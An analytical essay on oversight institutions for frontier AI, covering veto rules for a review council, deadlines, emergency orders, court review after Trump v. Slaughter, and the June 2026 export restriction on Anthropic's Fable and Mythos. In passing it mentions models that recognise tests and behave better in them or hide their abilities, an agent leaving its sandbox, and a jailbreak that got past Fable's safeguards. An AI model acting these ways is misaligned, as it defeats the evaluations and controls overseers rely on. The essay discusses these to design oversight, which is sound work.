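Suppose an inadequate safeguard would add one in a thousand to the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from approving an inadequate plan, L, is then $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). If blocking an adequate plan would delay a model by ten weeks, at $25 million a week, D is $250 million. The regulator should block a plan if it thinks the chance of inadequacy is above 250/1,250, or 20 percent, even if it thinks the plan is probably adequate.

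These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate L well for a rare catastrophe. If L were only $100 million, the regulator would have to be 71 percent sure. But the formula helps divide the work. The council can estimate p and explain what L depends on, while the regulator decides how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against a certain loss of sales and useful services.

### How many members should have to object

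Take a council of seven. Each member objects to an inadequate plan with probability 0.8 and to an adequate one with probability 0.2, and they judge independently. If q is the chance that one member objects, the chance of at least m objections is

Σ C(7, k) qᵏ(1 − q)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. The last column assumes that 10 percent of all plans are inadequate.

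| Objections needed to block | Inadequate plans blocked | Adequate plans blocked | Share of blocked plans that are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 79% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 76% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Out of 1,000 plans, 100 would be inadequate. A majority rule would block 97 of these and 30 of the 900 adequate ones. If a single member could block a plan, the council would block all 100 inadequate plans and 711 adequate ones, and developers and the regulator would soon stop taking its objections seriously. If blocking a plan required a unanimous vote, 79 of the 100 inadequate plans would get through.

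The right number of objections depends on L and D. The odds that a plan is inadequate start at 1 to 9. Each objection multiplies them by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and each member who doesn't object divides them by four. After a vote of four to three, the odds are 4 to 9, so the chance that the plan is inadequate is 31 percent. That is above the 20 percent at which blocking becomes the better choice in the example, though well below the 76 percent in the table, which also includes votes with five, six or seven objections. With three objections, the chance is 3 percent. A majority rule therefore suits this example and any other in which L is between 2.25 and 36 times D.

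One member should be able to block a plan over the disagreement of six colleagues only if L is more than 9,216 times D. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention rocket launches, where each station reports in turn beforehand and a single "no-go" holds the launch. But each station watches a different part of the rocket, so the others' approval is little evidence against a fault that one of them has found, and the crew can often try again soon. A review council could use a similar rule for small delays, perhaps letting any one member ask for an extra week of testing in their own field, while requiring four votes to block a plan.

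### When members make the same mistake

The seven members won't really judge independently, because they will all read the developer's tests. If a model recognises those tests and behaves better in them, the results can mislead the whole council.

Suppose that the members judge independently, as before, in half of all cases, and in the other half they all rely on the same evidence and vote as one person would. The majority rule then catches 88 percent of inadequate plans and blocks 12 percent of adequate ones. Only 46 percent of the plans it blocks are inadequate, down from 76 percent.

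Shared evidence also makes a unanimous vote a much less reliable sign that a plan is inadequate. If members judge independently, a seven-to-zero vote against a plan makes it almost certain that the plan is inadequate. If they rely on shared evidence in half the cases, the chance is only 36 percent, because most unanimous votes then come from members repeating the same error or insight. A five-to-two vote still gives 88 percent, since members in this simple model split only when they have judged for themselves. A real council would fall somewhere between these extremes, but a regulator should ask why the members agreed before treating a unanimous vote as proof that a plan is inadequate.

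Adding members to a review panel doesn't help when they all read the same report. It helps more if each member records a provisional view before the panel meets, and if a separate institute repeats the most important test.

### Two bodies that can both say no

The council and the regulator also screen plans together. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which a project goes ahead if any one screener approves it with those in which every screener must approve it.

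Suppose the council and the regulator each reject 80 percent of inadequate plans and 20 percent of adequate ones, again independently. If both must approve, 4 percent of inadequate plans and 64 percent of adequate ones get through. If one approval is enough, 36 percent of inadequate plans and 96 percent of adequate ones do. With one plan in ten inadequate and the L and D from the example, mistakes cost an average of $85 million per plan when both must approve and $45 million when one approval is enough. Requiring both becomes the better rule once L exceeds $2.25 billion. A second veto is therefore worth having for the most dangerous models but probably wasteful for the rest.

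George Tsebelis, whose work Seng and Biesenbender draw on, argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that each additional actor who must consent to a political change makes the status quo harder to leave, unless the new actor wants much the same as one who already has a veto. For AI, the effect of adding vetoes depends largely on the status quo. If a developer needs permission to release a model, each extra veto makes release harder. But if a developer may release a model unless someone stops it, as under the American state laws, requiring the council, the regulator and a court all to agree makes the release harder to stop. Campaigners for caution who ask for more vetoes should therefore check which system the vetoes would apply to.

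### Deadlines and silence

Every deadline needs a default outcome, because someone will eventually miss it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer gains by sending its evidence late and poorly organized, but treating it as refusal lets officials stop a model without anyone having to sign a decision.

The EU also has experience with officials who prefer not to decide. Committees of national representatives vote by qualified majority on many of the European Commission's draft decisions, and the Commission must adopt any draft they approve. But when the Commission reviewed the system in 2017, governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising genetically modified food and crops, so the decision always came back to the Commission. EUbusiness reports that in 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that it wasn't right for the Commission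 to have to decide on the weedkiller glyphosate because governments couldn't. The Commission then proposed new voting rules, which the environmental group Greenpeace's *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame* treats as an attempt to escape responsibility.

Both sides were trying to shift the blame, and a default rule allowed them to. A regulator's commissioners could likewise avoid blame for a decision on a controversial model by abstaining until the deadline passed. If the law let an objection stand by default, it should still require the regulator to record how each commissioner voted and who failed to vote.

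The decision rule can help in choosing what a missed deadline should mean. In the example, blocking is the better choice when the chance that a plan is inadequate is above 20 percent. If a council misses deadlines because it's short of staff, the late plans are probably ordinary ones, with about a 10 percent chance of being inadequate, and silence should count as consent. If it misses them because some plans are especially hard to understand, that chance may be 30 percent, and silence should count as refusal. Legislators can't know in advance which reason will apply, so the law could give the council one short extension, during which it must explain the delay.

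It would also be fair for each party's delay to count against it. If the developer fails to answer a question, the review period is paused and its old framework stays in force. If the council is late even after an extension, the regulator may decide without its opinion, since otherwise the council could veto any plan by doing nothing. If the council objects in time and the regulator fails to respond, the regulator can no longer override the objection.

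### Emergency orders

Deadlines of several weeks are too long when a model is already causing damage. ARI would therefore let senior federal officials in offices the law names halt the development, internal use or release of a model, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in service. These officials would have to consult their technical advisers. If government examiners saw an imminent danger that neither the standards nor the developer's framework covered, they would have to report it immediately, and officials could base an order on their report.

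The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request under an expedited procedure, but would lapse if the court hadn't ruled within a fixed period. The court should uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. The losing side could appeal.

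If ARI's plan had applied when the American government withdrew Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026, officials would have had to go to court by the end of the third day and show their evidence to a judge.

In ordinary disputes over safeguards, ARI defaults to the opposite, halting work until the dispute ends. The difference makes sense because the framework sets out the conditions for an ordinary halt, so the developer knew them in advance. An emergency order may rest on a danger that no rule covers, and officials could misuse such a power if it didn't expire automatically.

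If an order lapses when the court doesn't rule within a fixed period, the developer has a reason to slow the case down, so the period has to be long enough for a judge to hear technical evidence. If a judge took "substantial evidence" as a standard of proof to mean that severe harm was more likely than not, the court would strike down orders in cases where a 20 percent chance of that harm justified a stop.

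Rosenbacke and colleagues would also allow a short emergency stop, but only an independent body could extend it. Such a body would understand the tests better than a judge, but a court is harder to lobby, has more experience of hearing both sides quickly, and can enforce its ruling. A review council could give the court a brief opinion within the 72 hours, only on what the evidence shows about the danger and whether the proposed stop would reduce it.

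Some decisions to stop can be made in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a set amount, as the same paper points out, so nobody has to make that choice in a panic. A framework could likewise state that if an agent leaves its sandbox, the developer will shut down all runs of the same kind until someone outside the team has reviewed the logs.

A regulator can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it has to be reviewed before release. The regulator should also demand more certainty than usual at that stage, because it won't be able to correct a mistake later.

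### What delay costs

Developers can reasonably object that if one company pauses while others continue, it could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and note that countries face the same problem. Amodei has written that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Delay can also reduce safety. The new model may have better safeguards than the one customers are using, or may help defenders find security flaws before criminals do. D should include these losses as well as lost sales. A law could avoid some of them by letting a developer strengthen a safeguard at once and report the change afterwards, so that only changes that weaken a safeguard or have uncertain effects have to wait.

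One reply is that a suspensive veto can be worth having even when a permanent block would be a mistake, provided the wait is short and someone uses it to gather evidence. In the earlier example, the plan has a 10 percent chance of being inadequate. That is below the 20 percent limit, so without more evidence the regulator should approve the plan and accept an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose an extra test would detect 80 percent of inadequate plans and wrongly fail 20 percent of adequate ones. If the regulator blocks the plans that fail, its expected loss from mistakes drops to $65 million. The test is therefore worth up to $35 million. If delay costs $25 million a week, the test justifies holding up the model for one week but not for two.

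Solving the competition problem requires a rule that also covers competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers sign a contract whose requirements to stop take effect only once a set number of developers have joined. Many treaties take effect this way. The threshold keeps the first company to sign from being bound alone, but it doesn't protect that company from competitors that never sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a law. They also expect that a developer that can show who checked its model will sell more easily to hospitals and banks, which have to defend their decisions afterwards. That's plausible, but they give no sales figures, and they concede that the effect depends on customers asking who checked the model.

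They propose publishing how long the developer took to build each generation of models and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review defined beforehand. They don't claim that checking should take less time than building, but these figures would at least give the argument better evidence. Outsiders could more easily notice if developers keep starting new models before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one. They could also see whether reviews really cause the delays that companies complain about.

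The effect of a waiting period also depends on where in the process it falls. If a developer holds each model for two weeks before release while it works on the next one, customers get each model two weeks late, but the time between releases stays the same. If the developer has to wait two weeks before each training run, and can't start the next run until it has finished the last, the delays add up, and after four generations it is eight weeks behind a foreign rival that didn't wait. A government worried about competition will therefore prefer to put the wait just before release. But a wait at that point would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

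## Who checks the regulator and the council

Rules on vetoes and deadlines work only if the people applying them want to reach the right answer. A regulator or a council may have reasons not to, so a law has to specify who oversees each.

### Four ways a regulator can fail

A regulator can favour the companies it oversees, take orders from politicians, block models that are safe enough, or do nothing. Different checks work against each of these.

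| Failure | Most useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by industry | Public auditors and inspectors general, who can read the regulator's files | Leniency that officials sincerely believe in |
| Political direction | Criteria published in advance and reasons published afterwards, with court review | Informal requests that leave no record |
| Excessive caution | An appeal body that can look at the evidence again | Losses while the appeal runs |
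| Inaction | Legal deadlines and parliamentary hearings | Bad decisions made on time |

Capture can begin with an appointment. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes how William Humphrey joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer and competition regulator, in 1925. Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps along with close ties to timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

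The American testing institute now works through voluntary agreements with developers and, as Hatheway points out, describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Thomas would like part of the institute to become a regulator. Its current role is sensible for a testing partner but an awkward starting point for a regulator.

Courts and journalists seldom see the files that would reveal capture. Inspectors general can read them. They are investigators who work inside American agencies and also report to Congress. But President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, so an auditor who answers only to the legislature is probably a safer choice.

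Appeals favor approval because a developer with a blocked model has the money and the motive to appeal, but usually nobody can appeal against an approval. Suppose a regulator wrongly refuses ten plans and wrongly approves ten, and the appeal body corrects half the mistakes that reach it. Five wrongful refusals remain, along with all ten wrongful approvals. Officials who dislike losing appeals will also start refusing less often. A law could reduce this bias by letting the review council refer an approval to the appeal body.

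Hearings are useful against inaction because a parliamentary committee can ask why nothing has happened, even when there is no decision to contest. A council's published opinions would give the members questions to ask.

### How courts treat rejected advice

American judges usually ask whether an agency had evidence for its decision and explained it adequately, not whether its experts were right. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's 2008 ozone limit, which was above the range the agency's scientific committee had recommended. States and environmental groups argued that the agency had given no good scientific reason for departing from the advice.

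The court said the agency would have needed such a reason if the committee had found, as a matter of science, that ozone was likely to harm people at the upper end of its recommended range. But the committee hadn't made clear how much of its recommendation was science and how much was its own view of an adequate margin of safety, which is a policy judgement that Congress left to the agency. So the court upheld the limit protecting public health. (It sent back a related limit protecting plants and other aspects of public welfare.)

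A review council should write its findings and its policy views separately. A regulator would have to answer a finding such as "these tests would miss a model that hides its abilities" with evidence. If the council wrote only that "this framework is too weak", the regulator could reply that it weighs the risks differently, and a court would probably accept that.

Even a successful lawsuit can take too long to help. The same court found in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained its 2006 limit on fine particles. But the court left the limit in force, and the agency didn't replace it until the end of 2012.

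Challenging a failure to act is harder still. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a law requires, such as making a decision by a deadline, but they generally can't order it to enforce the law more vigorously. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. People who sue in federal court must also show that the inaction harms them personally, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

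British campaigners have won court cases against their government over its climate plans because the Climate Change Act gave ministers specific duties. An AI law could likewise require the regulator to decide on every objection from the council by a set deadline. Judges could then enforce the deadline, but the regulator would still make the decision.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

The FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

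On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the President was entitled to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled a 1935 decision in favour of the estate of William Humphrey, a commissioner whom President Roosevelt had dismissed for what seem to have been political reasons.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues in federal court, and the majority counts all of this as executive power. A federal AI regulator like the one ARI or ControlAI proposes would have similar powers. ControlAI's staggered terms would therefore no longer stop one president from replacing all the commissioners.

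Roberts, writing for the majority, also argues that with one person in charge, voters know whom to blame and whom to fire. The framers considered giving the president a council and decided against it. One of them, Charles Pinckney, warned that an able council would thwart the president, while with a weak one he would "shelter himself under their sanction". People raise the same worry about divided responsibility against a review council.

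The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor objects in her dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice. Justice Gorsuch agrees with the majority but worries about the result. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent. Presidents now control those powers too, so a company out of favour with the White House could face several agencies at once.

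The ruling leaves some room for independence. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from dismissal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, the Congressional Research Service explains. The National Constitution Center calls that decision narrow and says it means the administration should have let a governor argue her case before dismissing her. The exception would be unlikely to cover ARI's examiners, because they would copy the Federal Reserve's methods without sharing its history.

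The Supreme Court accepts that a body with "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule, which is more useful for a review council. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but it may not "foist those agencies upon the President". The Court contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can serve Congress.

An American council that only publishes opinions probably has the best chance of protecting its members from dismissal, especially if it reports to Congress, as the Congressional Budget Office does. A separate provision could require the regulator to respond to those opinions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A duty to explain departures from advice, which the Clean Air Act has imposed for decades,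 resembles such a rule. But no court has ruled on a council of this kind.

Any further power would weaken the council's position. A binding veto would apply a law to a private company, which is what the majority means by executive power. A suspensive veto probably would too, because the developer would have to wait. Even a right to demand a developer's documents is risky if the council can enforce it alone. In the United States, Congress may therefore have to choose between a council with a veto and a council whose members the president can't dismiss. Other countries don't have this problem. Britain's Parliament, for example, could give a review council the same protection as the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose leaders can't be dismissed without MPs' approval.

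Congress can still limit a regulator in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a large majority to agree, before an agency acts. Under such a rule, the agency might be unable to act if a president dismissed the opposition's commissioners.

A minimum attendance rule restrains a president who wants to use the regulator against a company, but it helps one who wants no regulation, because he could shut down enforcement by leaving seats empty. Since developers may release models unless someone stops them, the rule would need a default, such as an objection that stands until enough commissioners vote to override it.

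### Would a private board be more independent?

Thomas instead concludes from the ruling that any supervising agency, wherever it sits in the government, will follow the party in power, because a president can now dismiss its head. He therefore argues that independence must come from the nonprofit board of the industry body he proposes, which no president could dismiss.

He also tries to stop a politicised supervisor from taking over the board's work. The law would let the supervisor edit the board's rules only on certain subjects. The supervisor would have to invite public comment on its requests and give reasons for its actions, and courts could settle disputes.

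The president would still have considerable influence. The supervisor would approve the board's rules and budget and could veto people chosen to join it. A president could use these powers to delay or underfund the board, but would find it harder to dictate its decision about a particular model.

The stronger objection is that the board would answer to too few people. Developers and the sitting governors would mostly decide who joins it, and only the board could dismiss a member. The public would have a say only through the supervisor, which Thomas wants to keep at a distance from the board. If the board approved a model that then caused a disaster, voters could not remove any of its members.

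The objection also has a legal side. The Supreme Court cites the Boy Scouts and a society of florists as examples of bodies that Congress chartered without giving them government power. A board that can keep a model off the market looks much more like the FTC. In 2010 the Court struck down part of the protection from dismissal for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, even though Congress had created it as a private nonprofit corporation. Federal securities regulators appoint that board's members, while Thomas's board would mostly choose its own, so a case about Thomas's board may turn out differently.

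Thomas partly addresses the legal problem by letting the supervisor reject rules and hear appeals. However, the more control the supervisor has, the less independence the private board adds. His design may still be worth having for its expertise and pay, but using it to get around the *Slaughter* ruling replaces control by one elected person with control by a small group that nobody outside the industry elected.

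### The model restrictions of June 2026

That same month, the American government acted without any of these checks. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

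Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way around those safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

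On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. He did not publish any test that the models had failed in mid-June and then passed by the end of the month.

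Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes the safety commitments Anthropic made in return for the lifting of the ban. The company agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work diligently with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The quoted wording contains no threshold, date or consequence for failure. A council would have found these commitments easy to carry out, but it would have had no way to grade how ambitious they were.

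OpenAI faced a similar restriction on GPT-5.6, though the government issued no order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

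Outsiders can't tell whether the government failed here or, if it did, how. The order was too cautious if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but if the jailbreak was serious, lifting the order within three weeks may have been too lenient. People could suspect a political motive, because Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk". They could also suspect commercial influence, because Amazon sells its own AI models, although it is a large investor in Anthropic too. No public evidence supports either suspicion, and the government may have handled the matter well.

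Accountability met the standard the Supreme Court set that June, because the president has always been able to dismiss the Commerce Secretary and everyone knew which department had issued the order and lifted it. Voters knew whom to blame but could not judge whether he deserved it, and having one person in charge does little to help them unless he also publishes his reasons.

A published opinion from the council would have helped most before Fable's release. Fable's safety depended on how hard it was to get Mythos's abilities out of it. A council reviewing Anthropic's framework could have asked the company to state how much effort skilled attackers should need to get past the safeguards, and what would happen if somebody got through with less. When Amazon reported its finding, officials could have compared it with that figure.

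The council could have answered some practical questions with even a brief opinion in the days after the report. How much did the jailbreak add to what attackers could already do with other models? Would a ban on foreign nationals reduce the danger, when an American criminal could use the same method? What would Anthropic have to show before the government lifted the order? OpenAI could also have used the answer to the last question to learn what to expect.

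Secrecy would have limited what the council could say. It couldn't have described a working jailbreak without helping attackers, or revealed what American intelligence knew about foreign interest in the models. Some members might not have been able to read the evidence. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological testing, so a council with members from several countries would have had to leave part of the work to its American members.

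None of this would have stopped the council from publishing its vote, its general conclusion, and the conditions for ending the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for developers' decision records that would also suit governments. Officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence, and they would have to say why they were withholding anything and for how long. The record would also show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, and who made it.

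The OpenAI case calls for another rule, because a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge in court, and the 72-hour limit that ARI proposes for emergency orders wouldn't apply. The law could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing and send the council a copy the same day.

### Rules for the council itself

A government that can't ignore a council may try to fill it with allies, as the changes at the air-quality committee showed. Longer terms for members make this harder. If terms last T years and end at regular intervals, a government in office for four years fills 4/T of the seats, or all of them if T is four or less. With the three-year terms that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for their body, one government would fill every seat. With seven members on seven-year terms, it would fill four seats, still a majority.

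Terms would have to exceed eight years to prevent this, and someone who knows how to test models today may be badly out of date by then. It seems better to keep terms to five or six years and divide the appointments, with the government choosing perhaps three of seven members, the opposition two and scientific academies two. In the United States, Congress could bypass the president's appointment power this way only if the council had no executive power, which is another reason to keep it advisory there.

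Thomas would have the law either name his board's first independent members or set up a committee to select them, with people from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. A review council could also use such a committee to choose its first members, as long as developers had only a minority on it. Because the first members would all start together, they would need terms of different lengths.

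The rules for removing the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, are a good precedent. The head serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove this official, either by impeachment or, after a hearing, by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. A term that long wouldn't suit AI, but a single term would, because a member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone.

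A protected budget is less useful if the person in charge can refuse the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut it off in the yearly budget. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by the president, declined the next quarterly payment. A review council should therefore receive its levy automatically, and the law should set minimums for both the levy and the number of technical staff.

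Rules on conflicts of interest usually cover a member's current ties, but a member who hopes to join a developer next year also has a reason to go easy on it now. A ban of a year or two on such jobs would help, and the council should pay members during the ban, or only the rich could afford to serve. Hatheway imagines a network of independent research institutes with their own computing resources and stable funding. Such a network would eventually give the council more experts with no ties to developers.

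Council members who disagree with the majority should state in a signed dissent whether they dispute a fact or a value. The regulator could try to settle a factual dispute with another test, but it would have to make the choice itself if members differed only over how much risk is acceptable. Developers will quote a favourable dissent, so the majority should answer it in the same document.

Outsiders should evaluate the council too, and they could start with its forecasts. For example, the council might forecast a 70 percent chance that specialists will break a certain safeguard within six months. If it makes 20 such forecasts, and they are independent and 70 percent is the right probability for each, about 14 should come true, though 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. With 200 forecasts, the range would be roughly 127 to 153, which is narrower as a share of the total. A council that made five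 forecasts in each of 40 reviews could be judged fairly within a few years. This method doesn't directly test the council's judgment about rare catastrophes, but a council that is overconfident about jailbreaks is probably overconfident about catastrophes as well.

The legislature's auditor could run this evaluation and also check whether the council asked for the evidence it needed and met its deadlines. The regulator shouldn't run it, because it would be evaluating a body that criticizes it.

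Sunset clauses, which end a body or a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, suit the regulator better than the council. A limit on the regulator's powers, like the nine years in ARI's plan, is a safeguard. Gorsuch doubts that Congress could easily take powers back from a president who can veto the attempt, but powers that expire return to Congress without the president's signature. If an advisory council had a sunset clause, a president who disliked its opinions could end it by vetoing the law to renew it. The law could instead require Congress to debate the evaluators' report every few years and let the council continue unless Congress passes a law to abolish it.
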